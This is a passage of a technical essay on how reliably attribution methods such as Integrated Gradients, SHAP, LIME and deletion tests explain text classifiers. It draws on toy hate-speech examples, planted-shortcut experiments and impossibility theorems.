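When the tokenizer splits a word such as "sickening", a reader still wants one score for the whole word. With signed scores, such as those from Integrated Gradients, one can add the scores of the pieces. This preserves completeness, meaning that the scores still sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If one piece has +0.9 and the other −0.2, the word gets +0.7. Averaging would shrink a word's score merely because the tokenizer had split it, and taking the largest score would ignore the −0.2.

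The L2 norms of gradients can't be added across pieces. Two pieces with norms of 3 and 4, for example, have a joint norm of 5, not 7. Arras and colleagues use the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, both of which can be added.

Methods that remove parts of the text can remove a whole word instead of adding up the scores of its pieces, which may give a different result. If two pieces raise the logit by 1 only when they occur together, removing either one lowers it by 1, so their occlusion scores add up to 2, but removing the whole word also lowers the logit by only 1. The library of Poché and colleagues works with whole words by default because users find subword and special tokens hard to interpret.

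Developers and researchers often go one step further and average the scores of a word over many comments. The result is a ranked list of the words that supposedly matter most to the classifier:

G_w = average of s_w(x) over all comments x that contain the word w

Suppose a collection has one comment that reads "hate" and two that read "not hate". The occlusion scores for "hate" are +2, −1 and −1, so its average is 0. The word would come last in a list of influential words, even though removing it changes the logit of every comment. Averaging the absolute values gives 1.33, which shows that the word has influence but not in which direction. The Shapley values average +1, which makes "hate" look like consistent evidence of hatred and hides the effect of the negation.

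The entry for "not" would be misleading too. In this classifier, "not" has an effect only when "hate" is also present, but its average occlusion score of −3 could suggest that adding "not" to any comment makes it look much less hateful.

The list also depends on which comments are included. If an auditor includes only comments with a positive logit, both cases of "not hate" drop out, and the average for "hate" rises from 0 to +2. A rare word can top the list because of high scores in only two or three comments, so the number of comments behind each average should appear next to it. Summing the scores instead of averaging them avoids this problem but favours common words.

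Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation can be accurate for one text and others close to it without describing the model as a whole, and that a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse. Averaging a word's scores across texts is safest when the word affects the classifier the same way in all of them. In one example, a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity relied on "Posting", a word from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. For cases where context matters more, they propose SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of comments and shows each with its own explanation. A reader would then see "hate" and "not hate" side by side, with different scores for "hate".

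## Whether the scores show what the model used

A reader can check the scores for "not hate" by hand because the toy classifier has a one-line formula, but nobody can tell from BERT's parameters which words decided a prediction. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. Some delete the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes. Others build a shortcut into the training data, so that they know which words the model relies on, and check whether the scores highlight those words.

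### Deleting the highlighted words

Most deletion tests report two measures. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let R be the set of highlighted tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the highlighted tokens should make the model much less confident in its prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the model should make nearly the same prediction from those tokens alone as from the full text.

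The toy classifier gives "not hate" a 0.73 probability of being "not hateful". Without "not", the probability falls to 0.12, so a highlight on "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.61. With "not" alone, the probability is 0.50, so the same highlight has a sufficiency of 0.23. A highlight on "hate" does worse on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.23 and a sufficiency of 0.61.

The tests therefore favour any method that ranks "not" above "hate", as every method from the gradient norm to the Shapley value does. Because deletion tests use only the order of the tokens and ignore the size of their scores, they can't show whether "hate" should score −1 or +0.5.

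Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. If either of two insults is enough for the classifier to make its prediction, highlighting only one gives a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, but also a comprehensiveness of 0, which is poor.

The results also depend on how many tokens count as highlighted. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) follows a common convention and averages results over cut-offs at the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a 20-token comment, these are one, two, four and ten tokens.

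### Texts unlike anything in training

The usual objection to deletion tests is that the probability may drop because the masked text is unlike anything the model saw in fine-tuning, rather than because the evidence was removed. A comment with 95% of its tokens masked has only a word or two left, and fine-tuning normally includes nothing like it.

Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. For a single trained model, they point out, replacing the tokens undoubtedly caused the drop. Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but a model can't learn from that data how to treat masks that never occur in it. Its response to them therefore depends largely on pretraining, training settings and the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

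They illustrate this with a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, so every word's importance depends on the model's prediction for that token. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the importance of "good" is 0.05, and if it gives the mask token 0.50, the importance is 0.45. Nothing in the training data determines which of these scores a user will see.

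To fix this, they propose including texts with tokens removed in training. For every text in a batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

Training on cut-up texts also changed the deletion scores a great deal. On a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on cut-up texts. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the sufficiency of such explanations was −1.5 for ordinary models and 15.4 for the others. (A negative value means that the model was more confident about the fragment than about the full text.) Apparently the deletion scores had depended in good part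 on how easily odd inputs push an ordinary model to extreme probabilities.

The repair is more useful to developers than to auditors. A platform can train its next classifier this way, but an auditor asking why an existing classifier removed a comment can't retrain it without changing the model. The auditor can still choose how to remove tokens. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods by deleting random tokens and measuring the loss of accuracy. The two that lowered accuracy least were replacing tokens with a mask token and stopping the model from attending to the removed positions. Setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than masking. Averaging over words that BERT predicts for the gaps regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method.

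Their comparison of explanation methods raises a different doubt. Each method was allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. LIME did best among the methods that score tokens, well ahead of Integrated Gradients. But trying random sets of tokens and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A local search, which swaps tokens as long as the measure improves, did better still.

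A search that optimises sufficiency directly has an advantage in a test of sufficiency, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that LIME is bad. A deletion measure can itself be seen as an attribution method, in which case a high score may show only that two methods are similar. Occlusion is the clearest example, since its scores measure nearly the same thing as comprehensiveness.

### When 0.25 is a good score

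Some researchers use deletion measures to compare models, for example to argue that a new training method makes explanations more faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) identifies eleven studies at leading venues that made such comparisons, and shows that these comparisons can mislead even if every attribution is exactly right.

Their version of the test removes the tokens one at a time and averages the drop over all N steps:

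AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [ f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens) ]

The abbreviation stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring first gives sufficiency.

Two linear models, A and B, each take four inputs, all equal to 1. Model A has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1, and in both the weights are the correct attributions. Removing A's inputs in order of attribution, largest first, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For B the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. B has the higher average because it relies on fewer inputs, not because its attributions are better.

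Redundancy has a similar effect. If a model outputs 0.7 when at least one of two words is present and adds 0.3 when at least one of two other words is present, no order of removing the four words gives an average drop in output above 0.60. A hate-speech classifier that reacts to any of several insults would be limited in the same way.

The solution of Edin and colleagues is to find the lowest and highest values that any ordering could reach for a given model and text, and to place the score between them:

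normalised score = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Models A and B then both have a comprehensiveness of 1. Trying all orderings is feasible only for very short texts, because 12 tokens have 479 million possible orderings. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orderings token by token and keeps only the few most extreme. With BERT, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text on a powerful graphics processor. For models fine-tuned on one collection of news articles, the search had to keep 200 times as many orderings.

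The highest possible score varied widely. On short restaurant and business reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on reviews like those in the test. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Normalising the scores often changed which model seemed best explained, but it barely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model. An auditor who is only choosing between methods for a single classifier can skip normalisation.

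Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer reviews, DecompX, the best method, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, although both were fine-tuned on film reviews. A method that works well on one classifier may therefore work much less well on another with a similar architecture and the same task. Normalisation also does not solve the problem of strange texts, because the scores still come from masked inputs.

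### When methods disagree

Deletion tests assume that the model has learned something. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested attribution methods on data with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens and labelled them at random, so neither the tokens nor their positions could predict the label. One dataset consisted of full stops and commas, another of the words "table" and "the" with full stops, and a third of different punctuation marks in random order. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, with ten random seeds each. The models did no better than guessing.

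Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token had the highest score in each test sequence. Without any preference, each of the 20 positions should come first about 5% of the time. They measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1 (the Jensen–Shannon distance):

| Method, applied to BERT | Position preference in the three datasets |
|---|---|
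| Plain gradient | 0.39 to 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 to 0.23 |

For ModernBERT on the sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the first token. Integrated Gradients was less biased by position but favoured full stops over commas. In BERT, the favoured positions were mostly towards the end. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same amount on the third, but it had stronger biases towards particular tokens on all three. The results were statistically significant for every combination of model, method and dataset.

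A preference like this may reflect the model accurately. A network trained on random labels may still be more sensitive to the first token, because of its pretraining or some memorised noise, and a gradient that peaks there would then be correct. But the six methods had different preferences on the same models, so the models alone can't explain the pattern. Kamp and colleagues attribute it to the combination of method, model and random seed.

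The two deletion measures did not show that the plain gradient was the most biased method. On the punctuation marks, all six methods averaged between −0.07 and 0.01. The models' probabilities barely changed regardless of which parts of the text were left, so the measures could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

The preferences were weaker in models that had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned the same two architectures to recognise statements about causes, and the resulting models did so almost perfectly. Each test text consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so the most important sentence should come first, second and last equally often. Departures from this were mostly small, partly because three positions leave less room for uneven results than 20. For BERT, the most important sentence was slightly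 more often the last one, especially in non-causal texts, where the methods also highlighted more function words and punctuation.

Comments that a classifier labels harmless resemble the non-causal texts, because the prediction may depend on the absence of any strong signal. If a user asks why the system did not remove an abusive post, the highlighted words may reflect the attribution method more than the model.

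Disagreement can also be large in a classifier that works. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies a BERT model that fills in a masked word after "Patient has diagnosis" to predict from a transcript whether the speaker has dementia. The model classified 83% of the 48 test transcripts correctly. In all of them, the speaker was describing the same picture, known as Cookie Theft.

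One study used Integrated Gradients to list the ten words that counted most for dementia and the ten that counted most against it, then scored the same words with Partition SHAP. The methods agreed on the direction of 11 of the 20 words, where chance would give 10 on average, and the rank correlation was 0.362. However, they highlighted similar kinds of words, mainly the contents of the picture ("reach", "cookies") and conversational words such as "well". Either method would therefore lead to the same conclusion about whether the model reacts to the subject of the picture, but the two might differ on a particular word.

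These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde picked the 20 words because their Integrated Gradients scores were extreme, and other measurements of such words tend to be less extreme. They also averaged those scores over five random seeds but ran SHAP on only one. Scores varied considerably between seeds. The score of "reach", the word with the strongest support for dementia, had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

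A deletion test suggests that the Integrated Gradients scores were not faithful. Masking the 5% of tokens scored as the strongest support for dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia by only 0.008, and masking the top-scoring half raised it by 0.03. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde restored the supporting tokens to a masked transcript, the probability should have risen, but it fell by up to 0.09. The same method worked better on an ordinary BERT classifier for the same task, where restoring tokens raised the probability by 0.04 to 0.12. That classifier was slightly less accurate, at 81%, so choosing a model by accuracy would have led to less faithful scores. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not run the deletion test on the SHAP scores, which may be no more faithful.

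### Planting a shortcut

Neither deletion nor a comparison of methods reveals the correct answer. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained models in which they knew it. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data and made them predict the label according to one of three rules:

- Single token: one marker indicates class 0 and another indicates class 1.
- Token in context: the markers indicate the class only if a further special token is also present.
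- Ordered pair: both markers are present, and whichever comes first indicates the class.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that occur in real data. For instance, sentiment classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews, where "3" means nothing without the words that follow.

Bastings and colleagues planted each rule in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of some texts, inserting the special tokens at random places in the copies and setting the labels according to the rule. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

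They then checked that the models used the shortcut. All nine BERT models with a planted rule scored at least 99.7% on test texts in which only the rule determined the label. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which means that nothing else in the texts revealed the label. These results are good evidence that a faithful method should rank the special tokens highest.

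Bastings and colleagues measured how often that happened. For a one-token shortcut, precision is the share of texts in which the special token has the highest score. For a two-token shortcut, it is the average share of the two special tokens that appear in the top two. They ran the test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older recurrent network:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
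|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

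The ranges cover the three datasets and, in the two-token columns, both two-token rules. The figures for Integrated Gradients are those for logits.

On BERT, the gradient norm, the simplest method, clearly performed best. It found nearly all the planted tokens, while Integrated Gradients from the recommended zero baseline often missed a marker that decided the label on its own. The order was largely reversed on the LSTM, where the gradient norm usually found only one of two tokens, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients almost always found single markers.

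On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same results as gradient times input, whether the software takes one step or a thousand. This is probably because BERT normalises each token's vector right after the embedding step, which undoes a change such as halving all the embeddings. The model's output therefore stays the same along almost the entire path to zero, so averaging gradients over the path doesn't change the ranking.

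Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the raw components of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the toxicity data, a reader would have had to go through an average of 43 to 74 tokens in the resulting ranking to find the whole shortcut, compared with one or two with the norm. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which averaged the components, found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time.

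The test is somewhat unfair to methods with signed scores. In an ordered pair, one marker may count against the predicted class, as "not" counts against hatred in "not hate". A method that correctly gave that marker a negative score would lose precision. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem because it is never negative. But this can't explain the poor results for single tokens, where the marker plainly supported the prediction.

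The gradient's success on BERT can be reconciled with the strong position preference that Kamp and colleagues found if such a preference matters mainly when the model has no strong evidence. A planted token that always determines the label probably has enough influence to outweigh any preference, while a model with random labels has no such token. Most classifiers of contested speech lie between these extremes, so neither experiment predicts how well the gradient norm would do on them. Bastings and colleagues trained one model per setting, and their ranking doesn't extend to SHAP, occlusion or DecompX, which they did not test.

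Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut that could occur in real data. They put the name of one actor into some positive film reviews and the name of another into some negative ones. Their model was GPT-2, a language model that reads text only from left to right. Although only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the effect was large:

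| Test reviews | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

When names were planted in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. A far weaker shortcut, which appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and was right only 80% of the time, still lowered accuracy by 4 points. These shortcuts resemble the ones an auditor would worry about much more than an invented token that is always right does.

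To compare attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the misleading name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews. A useful method should give clearly stronger scores to the misleading name. LIME separated the two groups of names better than Integrated Gradients did. They also tested their own new method, head-based token attribution, which identifies the attention heads whose output pushes the prediction towards one label and traces that push back to the tokens. It did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another that reflects how far apart the two groups of scores were.

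Eshuijs and colleagues also switched those heads off. The average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a highlight, because it shows that the heads carried most of the shortcut's effect. But head-based attribution had an advantage in the comparison, since they had designed the method after studying the same shortcut in the same model. In other texts it may also highlight the wrong token, such as a sentence's final full stop, where GPT-2 can gather information about the sentence. They did not test the method on BERT or include the gradient norm in the comparison.

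### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which token to look for, but an auditor may not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. The experiments used only images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

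They called a model defective if adding the planted feature to images of other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the associated class, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%. They applied four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, and compared the heatmaps with an index of visual similarity. On this index, two random images score close to 0, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and those above 0.75 indicate high similarity.

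When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the heatmaps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.88. The methods did much worse with the blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut, however, might look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the heatmaps of defective and normal models on such images, and concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the defect. Their figures are less clear than this conclusion suggests, because the two models' heatmaps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an auditor usually has only one model and can't make this comparison, and the heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much.

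The heatmaps also raised false alarms that would have led someone reading them to suspect a sound model. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and ran a normal model on them, the heatmaps still resembled the ideal map for a model that uses only the tag, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81.

To find out what people make of such explanations, they asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the model might rely on an irrelevant feature and others did not. The median ratings for the defective model were as follows:

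| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people more hesitant about the defective model, but not enough to reject it. Adding a warning did not change the median response among people shown heatmaps. The only group that rejected the model received both a warning and scores for concepts the researchers had named in advance, including the planted feature.

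Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000, a difference so small that the measure is hard to interpret.

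Their alternative replaces the human observer with a trained classifier. They also used images, here computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and planted a shortcut in one class, either a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without it. The classifier, a second network, then learned to tell from a single explanation whether the explanation came from a model with the shortcut. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 models left out of its training, and guessing would give 0.5.

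Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the network was right at least 98% of the time even when the image belonged to another class and lacked the planted feature. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heatmaps that a person could use.

This is a good answer to the claim that the explanations lack the information, but it doesn't help an auditor who has a single classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut. The second network learned from labelled explanations of models with exactly the shortcut it later had to detect. To train it, someone has to know the shortcut already and build 200 models. The reply therefore doesn't contradict the user study, in which people looked at the explanations without such help.

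Neither image experiment shows how well people would do with text. A planted word might be easier to notice than a hospital tag, since a reader can ask whether "Muslims" or an actor's name should affect the label. But text also has counterparts to the blurred background, such as dialect, formal style or comment length, which are spread over many tokens. Bastings and colleagues limited their experiments to particular tokens partly for this reason. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

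False alarms could be at least as troublesome in text, because a highlighted identity word looks like proof of bias to anyone who already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to name the feature they suspect, then explain inputs that contain it, for the class it might favour. For a comment classifier, an auditor could collect comments that mention Muslims and explain the "hateful" score for each. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, however, the false alarms came from images that contained the suspected feature. Even if "Muslims" were consistently highlighted, the auditor would still need to change the word and check how the classifier responds.

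## What no scoring method can guarantee

Mathematical results published between 2022 and 2026 show that some of the failures described so far would remain in any attribution method of the same kind. But each result rests on assumptions, and text classifiers meet some of these better than others.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Suppose a model has a single numerical feature x and computes

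f(x) = x for x ≤ 0.5

f(x) = 1 − x for x > 0.5

The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. The output is 0 at both points, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 0. In Integrated Gradients, the slope of +1 on the first half of the path cancels the slope of −1 on the second half. The Shapley value is also 0. But the output still changes with x near the input, falling to −0.2 at x = 1.2 and rising to 0.2 at x = 0.8.

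The mirrored model, −f(x), rises with x near the input, and a model that always outputs 0 does not respond to x. All three models give x a score of 0, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. A nonzero score is no more informative. If f(0) were −0.7 and the first piece rose from there to meet the second at x = 0.5, x would score +0.7, although increasing x would still lower the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this kind of example. Their theorem applies to every attribution method that has two properties:

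- Complete: the scores have the completeness property described earlier, whether the baseline is one input or an average over many.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features to f does not change the score of x.

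Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a statistical test. The reader wants to know, for example, whether the output changes when x moves by up to 0.2, and may use any rule to get an answer from the scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the output does change, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it doesn't. Both are worst-case probabilities across all the models the reader considers possible.

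A reader who ignores the scores and answers "it responds" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. According to the theorem, no rule based only on complete and linear scores can beat this kind of guessing:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

For the last step of the proof, suppose the reader answers "it responds" with probability q after seeing a score of 0. The reader is then correct with probability 1 − q if the model is the constant one, and with probability q if it is f. The worst-case probabilities of a correct answer for the two kinds of behaviour can be no higher than these, so their sum is at most 1. The harder step is to show that for any two kinds of local behaviour, there are two models that show them near the input and still receive the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues do this as in the example, by keeping the model unchanged near the input and adjusting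 its slope further away, where the baseline lies.

This construction requires a feature that can vary continuously around the input, a baseline that includes values outside the range in question, and a reader who can't rule out piecewise linear models like f. Sufficiently large neural networks can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and for linear models the scores do show which way the output will move.

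The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. At x = 1 the gradient of f is −1, which correctly describes how f responds to a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always enough to determine this response if the change is small enough. For larger changes the gradient can also fail, as in the earlier example of a function that levels off.

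### The worst case and the typical case

A guarantee must hold for every model, so a few unusual models are enough to rule it out. Scores might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues first tested this on a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the actual slope in 25% to 50% of these models. The scores carry some information here, but they are often wrong about the direction of the slope.

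They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to tell which way the output moves when a feature increases and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better on images.

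Unlike an audit of a comment classifier, these experiments included no text. They changed one number, often a single pixel, by at most 10% of its range, which is a much smaller change than deleting a word. In the planted-shortcut experiments on BERT, Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline ranked a single decisive marker first far more often than chance. Finding such a marker is easier than predicting how the output will respond to a given change, but the result shows that scores from a trained text classifier can be informative. This doesn't contradict the theorem, under which an auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether a particular classifier is well-behaved.

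### From numerical features to words

Integrated Gradients treats the 768 numbers of an embedding as continuous, and the theorem applies to those numbers. But users edit words, and they can't increase a word such as "women" by 20%.

For a one-word text, a complete score measures exactly how masking the word changes the output, because it equals the output with the word minus the output with the mask. It doesn't measure the effect of replacing the word with another. Suppose a classifier gives a comment the same logit with "women" as with a mask in its place, and the rest of the comment has no effect. The score of "women" is then 0, but the same comment with "men" could have any logit, because the calculation never involved that word. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof carries over to discrete features with more than a few possible values, and a position in a BERT input can hold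 any of 30,000 tokens.

Even for deletion, the scores can mislead once a text has two words that interact. Consider a classifier that looks only for "rats" and "immigrants". In its training data, "rats" alone came mostly from harmless talk about pests, while the two words together usually formed an insult. With r and m equal to 1 when "rats" and "immigrants" are present, its logit for "hateful" is

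f = 2rm − r

For "immigrants are rats" the logit is 2 − 1 = 1. Both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the following scores:

| Word | Score | Logit if one deletes the word |
|---|---|---|
| "rats" | 0 | 0 |
| "immigrants" | 1 | −1 |

"Rats" lowers the logit by 1 when it stands alone and raises it by 1 next to "immigrants", so its score, the average of the two effects, is 0. A highlight would therefore mark only "immigrants", even though "immigrants" alone has the same logit as an empty text and deleting "rats" lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.73 to 0.50. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier penalises any mention of immigrants.

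Occlusion gives "rats" a score of 1 here, which is correct for deletion because the score is the change in the classifier's output when the word is deleted. It doesn't measure the effect of other edits.

### Two words that occur together

Another result concerns what happens when a developer trains the same classifier again. Suppose that in a set of training comments, "Muslims" and "terrorists" almost always occur together, and that these comments are usually hateful. A classifier can then learn to react to either word:

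| Classifier | Score of "Muslims" | Score of "terrorists" | Logit with both words | Logit with "Muslims" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A and B give identical outputs on comments that contain both words, so they fit the training data almost equally well. Which one a developer gets may depend on chance events in training, such as the order of the examples.

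Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that under such conditions no ranking of the features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.)

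The proof has two cases, because a complete ranking must put one of the two words first. If it puts "Muslims" first for classifier A and is stable, it also puts "Muslims" first for classifier B. But B's scores put "terrorists" first, so the ranking is not faithful to B. If it instead puts "terrorists" first for A, it is not faithful to A.

The proof assumes that training can produce both A and B, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often that happens. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable if two features are interchangeable in the data and training is random with no built-in preference for either. Each feature then ranks above the other in half of all training runs.

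Correlated features often change places in an importance ranking only if they are also about equally useful. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between models, while a pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance did so in only 2%. In a survey of 77 public datasets, which were also mainly tables of numbers, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of comparisons.

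Fine-tuned language models differ from such models because they start from pretrained weights, which matters for this theorem. BERT has already learned a great deal about "Muslims" and "terrorists" before it sees a label, so it does not start out indifferent between them, and all copies start from the same weights. Rankings should therefore be more stable, and a small experiment suggests they are. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five random seeds and ranked the tokens by the attention they received. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, but 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, including the pair "not" and "bad". Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of importance. The scores themselves can also vary a lot between seeds, as they did for the dementia classifier.

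### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP scores over all of them. With enough copies of A and B in equal numbers, "Muslims" and "terrorists" both average 1 and should be reported as tied. The ranking becomes stable because it no longer orders every pair. In tests on artificial data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs changed places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

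How many models are necessary depends on how close two features are. Let Δ be the difference between their average scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%, one needs about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measurements of tumour size, Δ was only about 0.15σ, which means 120 models. For a BERT classifier, each of these is a complete fine-tuning run, followed by SHAP calculations on a set of texts. A platform could afford 25 runs for an important classifier. An outside auditor normally lacks the training data and can't do even one.

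A user is also likely to want an explanation of one particular model's output, which the average does not give. If the platform runs classifier A, a harmless comment that mentions Muslims gets a logit of 2, and the full score of "Muslims" in A reflects this. The averaged score of 1 describes a collection of models, most of which never judged the comment. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone debugging a deployed model needs that model's scores, and they suggest adding a warning about instability.

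For the same reason, their claim that a single-model audit for discrimination amounts to a coin flip needs a qualification. An auditor who examines A and another who examines B will disagree about whether the classifier relies on "Muslims", but each will be right about the model they examined. An auditor would be wrong to assume that the finding still holds after the platform retrains the classifier, or that it describes the training data.

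### One number per token

Both problems would be smaller if a model simply added up the contributions of its tokens. Its output would then be

f = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M

with a fixed weight for each token that is present. Deleting a token would always lower the output by its weight, and the attribution methods that measure the effect of removal would agree.

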